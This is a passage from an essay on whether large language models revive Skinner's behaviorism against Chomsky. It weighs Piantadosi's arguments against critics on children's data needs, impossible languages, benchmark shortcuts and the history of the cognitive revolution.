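The psychologist Howard Gardner has also partly changed his mind. In *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right*, Gardner (2026) recalls that his neighbor Skinner used to tease him, "One day, you will see through all this cognitive baloney." Gardner now accepts that systems can learn from very large numbers of examples without built-in mental faculties.

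In a reply that Gardner prints, Steven Pinker separates Skinner's theory of learning from his refusal to explain behavior by what goes on in the mind. Pinker sees some merit in the theory, "as we see in LLMs", but insists that the models are "certainly not stimulus-response machines". He considers their hidden layers and attention mechanisms cognitive, and perhaps even a concession to Chomsky.

Language models are a good test of the part of Skinner's program that Pinker rejects, the attempt to explain speech without looking inside the speaker. An investigator can know an open model's entire training history and the exact stimulus, which nobody will ever know for a person. Yet Beckmann and colleagues had to look inside the taxi network to find out why it made illegal turns. They found that its signal for the taxi's location sometimes faded.

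### What Piantadosi's critics say about children

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, uses language models to argue against Chomsky, though he calls Chomsky's attack on Skinner "appropriate". He disputes the claim that children could not learn grammar unless much of it were innate. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had proposed built-in principles for pronouns, questions and the nesting of phrases. He argues that language models learned to handle all of these without having the principles built in.

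He also answers Miller and Chomsky's point that a child can't learn a billion probabilities in a hundred million seconds. People have about 80 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, too many for the three billion base pairs of the human genome to specify one by one. By the same arithmetic, a child's brain would never have time to form its connections. But one sentence can adjust millions of connections at once, so we can't infer how long learning takes from the number of quantities to learn.

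Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the main difficulty is how much data the models need. Children have heard at most about 30 million words by the age of three, when many can already speak largely grammatical sentences. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, ten thousand times as much. They cite mathematical results showing that no learner can acquire every computable language from a feasible amount of data and computation. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore start with a restricted set of possible languages, which is roughly what Chomsky claimed about children.

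Piantadosi accepts that networks have biases, and says he should have called them "relatively" unconstrained. But he denies that learners always need a lot of data to choose from a large set of possibilities. Each yes-or-no fact can halve the number of candidate grammars, so twenty well-chosen facts would pick one out of a million. Ordinary sentences are rarely that informative, however, and a learner still has to search the candidates.

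He also thinks that most of a model's training text teaches it about the world, and cites work in which models learned most grammatical features from 10 to 100 million words. Kodner and colleagues distrust the tests behind that figure. They found that in BLiMP, a popular set of sentence pairs, a model could get every subject-verb agreement item right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun.

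Children often overextend the regular past tense, as in "feeled" for "felt", but seldom overextend an irregular pattern, as in "wang" for the past tense of "wing", by analogy with "sang". According to Kodner and colleagues, English-speaking children make the second kind of error only about 0.2 percent of the time, and neural networks have failed for forty years to reproduce the asymmetry. If this is right, the networks learn past tenses differently from children, even when they end up equally accurate.

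Katzir (2023) rejects the proposal that language models are theories of human linguistic knowledge. Piantadosi discusses several of the universals Katzir names, including that no language uses palindromes as a sound pattern. A good theory should explain such gaps. Piantadosi answers that memory limits might explain this one, and that both children and monkeys can learn mirrored sequences, though monkeys find them much harder.

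Chomsky made a similar complaint about GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that a system that would learn impossible languages as readily as real ones can't explain why people speak only the real ones, and he compared the models to a physicist whose theory is "anything goes". In another interview he said deep learning is useful, like a bulldozer, but doesn't help us understand language. The Conversation's *Noam Chomsky turns 95* reports his view that the models imitate rather than learn.

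Researchers still dispute whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. GPT-2 models learned English more easily than any of the artificially altered versions tested, but *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points to other impossible languages, such as partly reversed ones, that models learn without trouble. It concludes that models learn as one would expect of a system without humans' innate biases.

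Human learners do use statistics. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of made-up words, run together without breaks. The next syllable was certain within a word but could be any of three at a word boundary. Afterwards, the infants could tell the words from other sequences of the same syllables. This shows that infants can use transition probabilities to find word boundaries, though learning grammar is a much larger task.

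### What bears on the models themselves

Most of these objections don't bear on how to explain language models themselves. A model that needed as much text as ten thousand children hear growing up, or that makes mistakes with "wing" that a child wouldn't, is a poor model of a child, but it may still have learned a grammar. Kodner and colleagues compare language models to airplanes, which tell us little about how birds fly. But airplanes do fly, and explaining how they do it is a separate task.

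The BLiMP objection bears on the models because a high score doesn't show that a model represents clauses if agreeing with the leftmost noun is enough to pass. A better test would include sentences where a verb doesn't agree with the leftmost noun. In "The senators that my niece admires are here", for example, the model would have to choose "admires" over "admire".

Piantadosi also offers an argument against the contrast between fitting statistics and having a theory. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether a force falls off with distance or with distance squared, and writes

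$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

At a distance of 2, the first law gives 0.5 and the second 0.25. If the measured force is 0.25, the best value of $\alpha$ is 0, and the physicist has chosen a theory by fitting a number. He argues that training a network does the same over a far larger space of theories, which nobody wrote down beforehand.

Kodner and colleagues reply that physics supplied both laws in the example and the fitting only chose between them, whereas with a language model somebody has to find out afterwards which theory, if any, the weights contain. They compare calling the network a theory to saying that a network that predicts the paths of three orbiting bodies replaces physics. Piantadosi agrees that researchers don't yet understand the models' representations well.

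Fitting can select a theory, so the fact that a model was only fitted to data doesn't show that it lacks one. But the orbit experiment showed that a network can make excellent predictions without finding the theory we would have wanted.

Predictions can still have value when the rival theory makes none. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, studied why English speakers accept "Someone rolled the ball" but not "Someone laughed the man". They argue that linguists' verbal accounts either make no precise numerical predictions or need extra assumptions and hand-prepared data to do so. They limit the claim to this part of grammar.

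### How far behaviorism fell, and why

In the usual story, Tolman and Chomsky refuted behaviorism and cognitive psychology replaced it. Piantadosi notes that many papers refer to a "refutation of behaviorism", often crediting Chomsky. If this story is right, the precedent is strong, because good arguments defeated a whole approach and similar arguments might do so again.

Several historians and psychologists doubt that a cognitive revolution overthrew behaviorism. Thomas Leahey argued in 1992 that American psychology's revolutions were largely myths and that the change was more gradual. William O'Donohue and colleagues (2003) found that the cognitive revolution poorly fits philosophers' leading accounts of how sciences change. José Watrin and Rosângela Darwich (2012) also treat the story of behaviorism's overthrow as a myth, though they don't deny that cognitive psychology became important.

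John Greenwood (1999) thinks that psychology really changed, but not because contrary results brought down an old theory. On his account, psychologists stopped treating inner states as shorthand for relations among observations and began to treat them as real processes with their own properties, much as electrons are more than a summary of voltages and currents. He traces this cognitive tradition back to the 1920s, long before Chomsky's review.

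The dates are another reason not to give the review too much credit. George Miller's work on the limits of memory and the first computer programs that proved theorems appeared in 1956, and Miller, Chomsky and the programs' designers spoke at a meeting at MIT that September. Cognitive psychologists had the computer as a new model of the mind three years before Chomsky attacked Skinner.

Gardner says that as a student in the 1960s he adopted the judgments "and the prejudices" of his teachers and of Chomsky about behaviorism, and "cheered from the sidelines". One man's recollection can't show how a whole field changed its mind, but it is a reminder that people can abandon a theory before it has been refuted.

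Parts of behaviorism survived. Behavior analysts still have their own journals, methods and professional association, ABAI, whose blog now cites machine learning as evidence against Chomsky's claim of an innate language faculty. Nicoladis, Petursdottir and Sturdy reviewed research since the Skinner-Chomsky debate and found that cognitive approaches to language learning still use basic learning principles. The Rescorla-Wagner rule dates from after behaviorism's supposed defeat.

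Even so, associative learning lasted partly because its defenders stopped claiming that animals learn stimulus-response bonds. Rescorla wrote in 1988 that animals in conditioning experiments learn relations among events that they represent in complex ways, and that the old idea of a new stimulus coming to trigger an old response was inadequate. This view is much closer to Tolman's than to Hull's.

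All this makes behaviorism's decline a weaker precedent. A single case would be modest evidence even if its cause were clear, and here fashion, computers and new experimental methods contributed alongside the arguments. A theory's popularity alone is weak evidence of whether it is true. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, makes a similar point about Chomsky's own school, attributing its present crisis to limited social ambitions rather than a lack of rigor.

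A precedent on the other side is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism of neural networks for treating learning as "a sort of statistical modeling", which they thought could not produce the systematic rules that much of human thought requires. Their arguments were serious and convinced many philosophers and psychologists for two decades. But researchers then built much larger networks, with new architectures, that learned to do many of the things Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought were out of reach.

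*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) suggests that Chomsky's theory may now have the problem he attributed to Skinner's in his review, that too few experimental observations support an elaborate structure.
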